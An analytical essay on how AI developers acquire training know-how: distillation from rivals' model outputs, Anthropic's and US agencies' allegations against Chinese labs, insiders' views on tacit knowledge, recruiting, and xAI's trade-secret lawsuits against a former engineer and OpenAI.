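If one attempt in three succeeds, and people hear of every success but only one failure in five, the apparent success rate is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2), or 71 percent. Nobody knows the real value of *v*, the share of failures that people hear about.

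Survivorship bias also hides failures inside successful companies, such as Meta's unreleased Behemoth. If they were public, these failures would be among the best evidence of what a team did not know.

Counting failures has the opposite problem, since a company can learn to train good models and then stop for lack of money. Counting 01.AI as a failure makes the know-how look harder to acquire than it was. A fair count would record separately whether a company ever trained a strong model for its time and whether it still does. 01.AI and Mistral are both successes on the first measure, but 01.AI no longer trains strong models and Mistral has fallen far behind.

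Some attempts are too recent or too private to classify. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the American start-up's pretraining is 16 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and 29 times as efficient as that of V4 Pro, measured by the compute needed to predict text equally well. If the claim is right, Magic has more know-how than companies with far better-known models. Reflection would have counted as a failure in August 2026, before Beam, when it had raised $4.6 billion and released no model of its own.

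## Learning from the outputs of rivals' models

Some of the companies that caught up fastest may have done so partly by distillation, which means training on the outputs of rivals' models. A developer can use distillation to give its model a skill without hiring the people who first produced it, reading the papers that describe it or repeating the experiments behind it. A short lag may therefore mean that a company learned to train models well, copied well, or did some of each.

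### How distillation works

The developer starts with a large set of prompts, such as programming problems. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. After throwing out bad answers, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest token by token, as in pretraining. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *n* tokens, training reduces this loss:

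*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *q* is the probability that the student gives it. The average loss is the sum of the teacher's own unpredictability, which training cannot change, and a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, which is zero when the two match. This training therefore teaches the student to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes, but not to surpass it. A developer can do somewhat better by keeping only answers that pass a check, such as code that runs.

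Copied answers also make reinforcement learning easier to start, because a model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from it. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each task. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the model will succeed at least once on only 1.6 percent of tasks. If training on copied answers first raises the rate to one in ten, that share becomes 81 percent. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a small amount of copying can save a lot of compute later.

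### Text that other models left on the web

The mildest form of copying is unintentional. People have posted a great deal of AI-written text and code online since late 2022, so a developer that trains on recent web pages learns something from the models that wrote that material. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers said they had not deliberately included other models' text in V3's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

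Nobody has measured how much training on rivals' outputs helps, and it is hard to avoid. Microsoft AI did not deliberately include model-written text in its pretraining data and tried to filter it out of the web pages it collected. But those pages run to September 2025 and its public code to June 2025, by which time many programmers were using AI assistants. About half of its training text was code.

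### Starting data from open models

A developer can also deliberately use another model's answers to prepare its own model for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines did this with Inkling, using open models that included Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It did not need an account with Moonshot because Kimi K2.5 has open weights. Meta reportedly trained on the outputs of open models too.

Thinking Machines Lab says this step took a small fraction of the compute. It could still be important, for the reason above, but Inkling's results suggest that most of its ability came from elsewhere. Inkling scored higher than Kimi K2.5 on SWE-Bench Pro (54.3 to 50.7 percent) and Terminal-Bench (63.8 to 51.3 percent), and about the same on hard academic questions. Imitating Kimi K2.5 would probably not have made Inkling better than it, although Thinking Machines did not name all the models it used, and some may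 have been stronger.

### Querying closed models against their terms

The most serious accusations concern closed models, whose owners forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but gave no details. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published that September, covers seven developers.

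| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
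| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

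The companies mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, which is more useful for training a model than a bare answer. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the thinking behind a finished answer. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude include its reasoning in the reply and, according to Anthropic, used the results to train three versions of Qwen. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and saved exchanges for training.

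The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer learned. Some exchanges were customers' requests, and most of Zhipu's went into cleaning reasoning that it had already collected. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. The counts may also be too low, because Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that the June accusation against Alibaba covers 28.8 million exchanges since late April. These overlap with the 151 million, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. SCSP, an American policy group, treats all these figures as the provider's allegations.

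The February counts also do not match the companies' success, since DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges but had come closest of the three to the frontier. Most of what Anthropic alleges against DeepSeek dates from July 2026, three months after the release of V4.

### The American government's case and the Chinese replies

The White House took up the accusations in April 2026, when its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

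In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further and called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. They inferred this from the campaigns' sophistication and scale, which they put at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. But a large campaign can still be a small part of a company's work, and DeepSeek alone used 33 trillion tokens to pretrain V4.

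The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. The agencies may have meant the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released, in which case most of the list is irrelevant to the original R1. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. DeepSeek's paper describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples.

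The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so this data could only have been used in the last stages of training. In its own September account, Anthropic describes one attempt to take data from Fable, which Zhipu made and then abandoned.

None of the six accused companies immediately answered requests for comment on the agencies' claims, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Chen and Zhang (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times about the June accusation either. They quoted Tian Feng, a defender of the Chinese companies who used to run a research institute at SenseTime. Anthropic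 accused SenseTime three months later.

China's Ministry of Commerce has answered instead. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it rejected the claim about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States. In September it called the agencies' claims groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

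The ministry is right that distillation is common, as Inkling shows. But this does not answer the charge of fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic describes in too much detail to dismiss. Anthropic has an interest too, since it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the limits have failed. Anthropic gives much better evidence that the querying took place than that this progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

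### A model trained without distillation

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is the nearest thing to a control. Microsoft AI says it trained the model without distilling anyone else's, and that the model had seen no reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. The table compares it with models of similar size. The figures for the other models come from Thinking Machines Lab, which took many of them from the models' developers.

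| Model | Release in 2026 | Active parameters | Use of other developers' outputs | SWE-Bench Pro | AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June | 35 billion | None, according to Microsoft | 52.8% | 94.5% |
| Inkling | July | 41 billion | Starting data from open models | 54.3% | 97.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January | 32 billion | Alleged by Anthropic | 50.7% | 95.8% |
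| Kimi K2.6 | April | 32 billion | Alleged by Anthropic | 58.6% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 49 billion | Alleged by Anthropic | 55.4% | 96.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 40 billion | Alleged by Anthropic | 62.1% | 99.2% |

The models' mathematics scores differ little, and the exam has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. On software, Microsoft's model scored about a quarter of the way from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6. If Moonshot's progress was steady, it passed that level in February, about four months before Microsoft. GLM-5.2 came out in the same month as Microsoft's model and scored nine points higher.

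Microsoft also compared the models before post-training, which helps show at which stage of training the difference arose. It measured how many bits per byte each base model needed to encode four collections of unseen text. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits, and the measure does not depend on how the model divides text into tokens.

| Unseen text | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2 | MAI-Base-1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
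|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.2505 | 0.2478 | 0.2441 | 0.2401 |
| Questions and answers | 0.4549 | 0.4459 | 0.4421 | 0.4344 |
| Science and engineering | 0.4149 | 0.4038 | 0.3978 | 0.3939 |
| Mathematics | 0.4075 | 0.3853 | 0.3844 | 0.3788 |

Microsoft's base model did better than Kimi K2's on all four tests, by 0.2 to 1.5 percent. Only V4 Pro, which is larger, beat it. Microsoft chose the tests, and the code comes from its own training program, so the comparison may favour its model a little. Moonshot may also have improved its base model between K2 and K2.6. Even so, Microsoft's pretraining was evidently good, and its shortfall on software probably arose in post-training, where distillation has most of its effect.

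Differences in experience would produce the same pattern. MAI-Thinking-1 was the first model that Microsoft AI developed with its new process, while Moonshot and DeepSeek had been building reasoning models since at least early 2025. But Microsoft also had more money than either, so its lag could understate the help that the others got. A single comparison between companies this different can only suggest the size of the effect.

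Microsoft also avoids distillation because it believes that imitated ability is less robust, and so makes a worse starting point for long reinforcement learning. Inkling is some evidence against this, since its reasoning scores rose steadily during reinforcement learning even though Thinking Machines started from other models' outputs. Microsoft reports a similar rise for its own model.

### How much of the catching up distillation could explain

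Distillation can supply answers, a style of writing, reasoning to imitate and grades for a student model's work, but it cannot replace pretraining. If Claude's replies to Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, 151 million of them would total about 300 billion tokens, or 1 percent of what a large model is now pretrained on. That would still be a lot of post-training data, since Reflection's Beam made a little over 100 million attempts in all of its reinforcement learning.

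Saved answers also don't show how the teacher's developer kept a training run stable or used its chips well. Distillation would not have fixed Arcee's unstable experts or Microsoft's repetitive science text. But developers can also use a rival's model for engineering work, which can help with such problems. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments and internal software and to study model architectures, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Any paying customer can use a model for much of this work.

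A developer that copies a rival's model also has to wait for the rival to make each improvement. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3 Zhipu collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American developer's best model and used Claude to grade them. GLM-5.3 became the best open model at such tasks, but Epoch AI estimates that it was still six to seven months behind the closed models. Without the copying it might have been further behind.

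The timing of China's progress also limits how much of it distillation can explain. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025. The security agencies date the first campaigns to late 2024, when most of that narrowing had already happened. Developers had trained on ChatGPT's answers before then, though nobody has counted how much. After January 2025, the gap widened to about 9 points by November 2025 and narrowed to about 5 in July 2026, while the alleged querying grew. That is consistent with distillation having helped, but SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate its effect from that of good engineering.

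As a rough upper estimate, distillation has shortened the lag behind the leaders by five or six months. By the earlier calculation, a developer with the leaders' methods and a tenth of their compute should be about ten months behind, but the best open models have usually been only four or five months behind on public benchmarks. Better engineering probably explains some of that difference, at least for a company like DeepSeek. Microsoft's four-month lag behind Moonshot on software suggests a slightly smaller effect, though that figure could be too low or too high. On private benchmarks, open models were 8 to 10 months behind, which leaves hardly any difference to explain. That is what one would expect if copied answers raised scores mainly on familiar kinds of task.

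Distillation explains even less about the American entrants. Anthropic took the lead on Epoch AI's index, which a developer cannot do by imitating its rivals, and the security agencies list xAI's Grok among the models that others copied.

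## What insiders say and what companies do to keep their knowledge

Training on a rival's outputs can raise a model's scores, but it doesn't teach a developer how the rival trained its model. Since 2024, people at the leading developers have talked publicly about how much of that knowledge outsiders can get. Most of them benefit if people believe them. Companies also show how much they value their knowledge when they bid for staff, restrict where former employees may work, or go to court.

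### Unwritten knowledge in post-training

John Schulman, who was then leading post-training at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that post-training was "something of a moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily match. He said a company can't set it up immediately because it takes many skilled people and a great deal of tacit and organisational knowledge.

OpenAI benefits when investors believe in this moat, but Schulman also gave a reason to doubt it. A developer can train on another model's outputs, or use another model to judge which of its own model's answers is better, and he said this "catches you up to a large extent". He expected some smaller companies to do it and thought the larger ones probably did not, partly out of pride. This concession weakened his employer's position, so it is more believable than the claim about the moat.

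His later career fits both statements. At Thinking Machines, a small team took about six months to build the post-training for Inkling, starting with examples from open models. Inkling was still well behind the leading models on long tasks.

Schulman also suspected some accidental copying. When a developer pays people to write or rate answers, some of them may paste the task into a chatbot. That could help explain why chatbots from different companies write alike.

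Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, sounds more optimistic about newcomers. In *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an Interconnects article that draws on his off-the-record talks with leaders of frontier labs, he calls post-training "far more approachable" than pretraining for companies outside the frontier, though still extremely hard. A team can improve post-training almost continuously, while improvements to pretraining must fit into a few large runs a year.

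Lambert's example is Tülu 3, a published post-training recipe that the institute applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The project ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024 and had more than 20 authors. The team evaluated about 1,000 versions of the models, using 100 to 600 GPUs at a time. About 80 percent of the experiments used the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and finished in less than a day. Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could now apply the same approach. He estimates that going beyond what others have documented takes about ten times the resources of repeating it.

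Lambert's institute publishes recipes, so he has an interest in their being useful. But his account contradicts Schulman's less than it seems. The Tülu team targeted about ten evaluations, while a leading laboratory targets hundreds, and Lambert says nobody has settled on good practice for managing that many. Schulman was talking about the larger task of making a model that does everything its users want. So a newcomer can probably learn the basic methods from papers, but not how to run post-training for a full product.

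Some of that know-how doesn't even spread within a company. Lambert thinks this is in many ways inevitable because the best employees hold so much of it, but he advises companies to try to spread it more widely.

### Repeating GPT-4 and attempting GPT-4.5

In an April 2025 podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked some of the people who had made GPT-4.5 how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had worked on the pretraining, guessed five to ten people. His colleague Daniel Selsam said that just finding out someone else has done something makes it much easier to do.

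GPT-4.5, by contrast, took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the conversation. The team began the project about two years before the release, knowing a large new cluster was coming. It spent about a year preparing, with several very large test runs, before starting the main training run.

The run was difficult even for OpenAI. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes passages from the podcast describing how no single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers spread the training over several. Early on, they projected that the run would take about two years, but the estimate shrank as they fixed problems along the way. When something in the curves looked bad, it turned out to be harmless about half the time. The engineers also investigated a crash that would have been easy to ignore because it happened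 only once in every hundred or thousand steps.

Deciphr AI's notes also describe a fault whose possible causes the team had discussed and voted on. The cause with the fewest votes, a simple summation function in PyTorch on a code path that most users never reach, turned out to be the right one. Fixing it removed several bugs that had seemed unrelated. A newcomer could hardly have read about this fault beforehand, because most PyTorch users would never have encountered it.

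Paino's estimate is for OpenAI's own staff, using OpenAI's code, records and chips, so it doesn't show what five outsiders could do. It suggests that most of the work of building a leading model is finding out what works at a new scale, and that few people are needed once that is known. Selsam's remark is consistent with Cottier's finding that the main thing DeepMind and Google lacked was the conviction that larger language models would be useful. A newcomer learns that they are useful as soon as the leader announces its model.

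The insiders' disagreements may partly reflect which stage of training they know. Schulman, who stressed unwritten knowledge, worked on post-training, where developers had published relatively little by 2024 about how they made a complete product. Paino was talking about re-creating a model that OpenAI had finished training almost three years earlier. The GPT-4.5 team's description of its newest pretraining run sounds much more like Schulman's account.

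### Secrets that fit in a few lines

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described know-how that is much easier to pass on. At a March 2025 event, he said the industry's algorithmic secrets included "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He was asking the American government to help protect companies from industrial espionage, particularly by China, and said people were surely trying to steal such secrets and might be succeeding. He therefore had a reason to present them as valuable and easy to steal.

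His other figures make it possible to estimate how much time such a secret saves. Amodei said that the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence falls about fourfold a year, which is close to the MIT estimate of shared progress. If a method makes compute *m* times as effective, then its value in months of progress is:

months = 12 × ln(*m*) / ln(4)

On a training run that costs $1 billion, a method that cuts the necessary compute by 10 percent saves $100 million. Here *m* is 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, and the formula gives 0.9 months, so lacking this method would put a rival less than a month behind. Amodei also said that spending on training rises about tenfold a year. At that rate, a year later the same 10 percent would save $1 billion but would still equal less than a month of progress. But a company could have several such secrets, which together might give it a substantial lead.

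Amodei said DeepSeek was the first company in China to produce engineering innovations like those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and that it had spent billions on research and development, as American companies had. He did not think its engineers' know-how was stolen. Eleven months later, Anthropic argued that Chinese progress depended in significant part on American models. Anthropic had collected much more evidence of querying by then, but Amodei's earlier assessment is a useful check on that argument.

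DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in his July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that keeping methods closed gives only a temporary advantage and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's protection was its team, whose members accumulate know-how as they work. A rival could copy what DeepSeek published, he said, but "replication requires time and cost". He argued that Nvidia's chips also held no secrets in theory, yet a new team would need time to reach the next generation.

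Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers, his own company included, needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Together these make a fourfold gap, or 12 months by the formula above. This was only a guess, but it is close to the gap of one or two years that he said people in China often mentioned.

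He also had reasons to favour openness. As a follower, DeepSeek had less to lose by publishing, its owner funded it, and he said that publishing earned the company respect and gave its researchers a sense of accomplishment. He has kept this position even though those conditions have changed. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of a meeting with investors in 2026, when other developers were already borrowing many of DeepSeek's designs. Liang still expected AI systems to be open and credited teamwork by "regular people" instead of individual stars. DeepSeek has been much more open about its designs than about its data. Its reports give few details on data, although Liang had blamed data for half of the gap.

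Amodei and Liang could both be right, because a single method may leak easily while the ability to find the next one stays with the team. A leading company would then stay ahead by finding new methods faster than the old ones spread.

Schneider and Hauser asked two outside observers what a government would gain by stealing GPT-4's weights and reading OpenAI's emails for a few months. Shawn Wang thought it would still lack much of the expertise for managing very large clusters, some of it specific to the data centre that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. His co-host Alessio Fanelli, an investor, added that the government would already be about two years behind, because GPT-4 had been trained so long before.

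### How many months is inside access worth?

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to estimate the value of inside access. He guessed that seeing an AI company's private information would help him about as much as seeing everything semi-public about AI, including rumours, from 2.5 months in the future. This was close to the median answer from company staff he had asked. His survey was informal, and he called for a proper one.

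Shlegeris's figure reflects what would help him make AI safe, not how far a rival would advance with the same access. He thought companies' private knowledge of safety training was the most useful, and their knowledge of algorithms and architecture the least. He regularly talks to researchers at the leading companies, so he also hears more than most outsiders do.

One of his reasons does concern training know-how: Shlegeris thinks the companies have little "secret sauce", because open-weight models are close behind despite having less compute and worse data. He conceded that distillation probably makes the methods behind these models look closer to the leading companies' methods than they are. He also named exceptions, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla result and OpenAI's early work on reasoning. OpenAI had a reasoning project called Q* by November 2023 but did not show its first reasoning model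 until September 2024. During those ten months, access to that project would have been worth much more than his average.

A reader objected that reading everything inside a laboratory teaches less than running experiments there or being able to question the people who ran them. This objection matters more for know-how, because Shlegeris's comparison covers information that someone could read and leaves out what people learn only by doing the work.

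People had argued about the same question on an online forum in about 2022. One participant wondered whether a well-funded new organisation could match OpenAI and DeepMind, or whether those laboratories were building up assets that money could not easily buy, such as know-how, working practices, internal tools and relationships with outside organisations. Someone suggested judging this by the number of authors on papers about large models, often 20 to 40. One objection was that this count doesn't show how long each author worked on the project or how much each contributed. The participant who had asked the question guessed that a project had two to five somewhat specialised teams.

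In another reply, the writer argued that the infrastructure for training large models was not very hard to replicate, because Anthropic's experienced founders had set it up in less than a year. The writer also argued that experience was not essential, because EleutherAI had trained fairly large models with talented amateurs, but still expected established laboratories to gain a bigger advantage as the field became more complicated.

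That forecast has been only partly right. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all founded in 2023, came within six months of the frontier, so a newcomer could still catch up after the methods had become more complicated. But Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek later fell back. The advantage the writer expected seems to affect how long a company can stay near the frontier more than whether it can get there.

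### What companies pay for

Some researchers think their know-how is almost impossible to copy. One of them called it "tribal knowledge" in a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, excerpted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, though that researcher's pay depends on the knowledge being rare. According to the same article, researchers from competing companies have shared homes in San Francisco and discussed new papers there, looking for hints of the next breakthrough. If so, the knowledge may be hard for outsiders to acquire but pass fairly easily between competitors' employees.

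The very large packages that Meta offered in 2025 show that the company valued these people, but not exactly why. Meta may have been paying for skill, since a researcher whose idea saves 10 percent of the compute for a $1 billion run could repay a $100 million package. It may also have been paying for speed. Reflection rents chips for about $150 million a month, and at that price a veteran who prevents three weeks of wasted computing saves about $100 million. Or Meta may have wanted to weaken its competitors by hiring away their researchers.

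Money was not always enough to hire researchers. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Mark Zuckerberg failed to hire OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever or its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and candidates who visited his homes discussed Meta's chances of winning with each other. Researchers therefore seem to choose employers partly by who is likely to succeed, which makes it hard for a company that has fallen behind to catch up by paying more.

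Google DeepMind's contracts are clearer evidence that a company wanted to keep its people from competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain could not join a rival for six months after leaving, and some senior researchers for a year, and that the company paid some of them during this time. DeepMind got no work from the people it paid, so it can't have been paying to use their skills.

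A long break reduces the value of a researcher's recent secrets more than it reduces their general ability. If methods improve fourfold a year, someone who has been away for six months knows methods that need twice as much compute as the newest ones, or four times as much after a year. But that person is still good at designing experiments and reading a loss curve. DeepMind may think that much of what its departing staff know goes out of date within a year, or it may want to deprive a rival of a good researcher for that long.

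The restrictions have not kept DeepMind's staff from leaving, and the company's ratio of hires to departures fell steeply between 2023 and 2026. DeepMind also can't use such contracts in California, where the law makes most of them void. Shawn Wang told Schneider and Hauser that employees there can't take a company's intellectual property but can take the knowledge they gained by working there. Developers in California therefore have to rely mostly on trade-secret law to restrict departing employees.

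### xAI's lawsuits

On 28 August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's law on computer access, and fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI said he quit three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares, and later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets.

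According to the complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, Li renamed and compressed files, uploaded them to a personal system, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He also allegedly changed important passwords after receiving a letter from xAI, then said he could not remember them. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accused him of taking its "entire code base". At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, since he was also under criminal investigation.

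xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September 2025, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* replied that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or even knew about the secrets. Judge Rita Lin agreed and dismissed the case on 24 February 2026, with permission to amend it. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes her as writing that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent". She added that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but they were not defendants in this case.

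The amended complaint relied on how OpenAI had recruited Li, including a presentation during recruitment. Lin dismissed it on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July. Civil appeals there often take a year or more.

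Lin did not decide whether OpenAI had benefited from anything former xAI employees knew. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, notes that the case ended before xAI had to show how it could prove that OpenAI used a stolen secret. Such proof would be hard to find, because a better learning rate or data mixture leaves no obvious trace in a finished model, and a rival could have reached the same choice through its own experiments.

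The lawsuits are weak evidence of whether written or unwritten knowledge matters more. A company can sue over copied files because the copying leaves a record, but there is no such record when an employee remembers which experiments failed, and employers generally can't stop people from using their skills elsewhere. Trade-secret cases will therefore mostly concern documents even if unwritten knowledge matters more. Some cases aren't about training. Apple's 2026 suit against OpenAI, which also involves former employees, is about consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*.

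Musk has since said that xAI rewrote all the software it used to train and run its models, which is some evidence that written secrets lose their value quickly.
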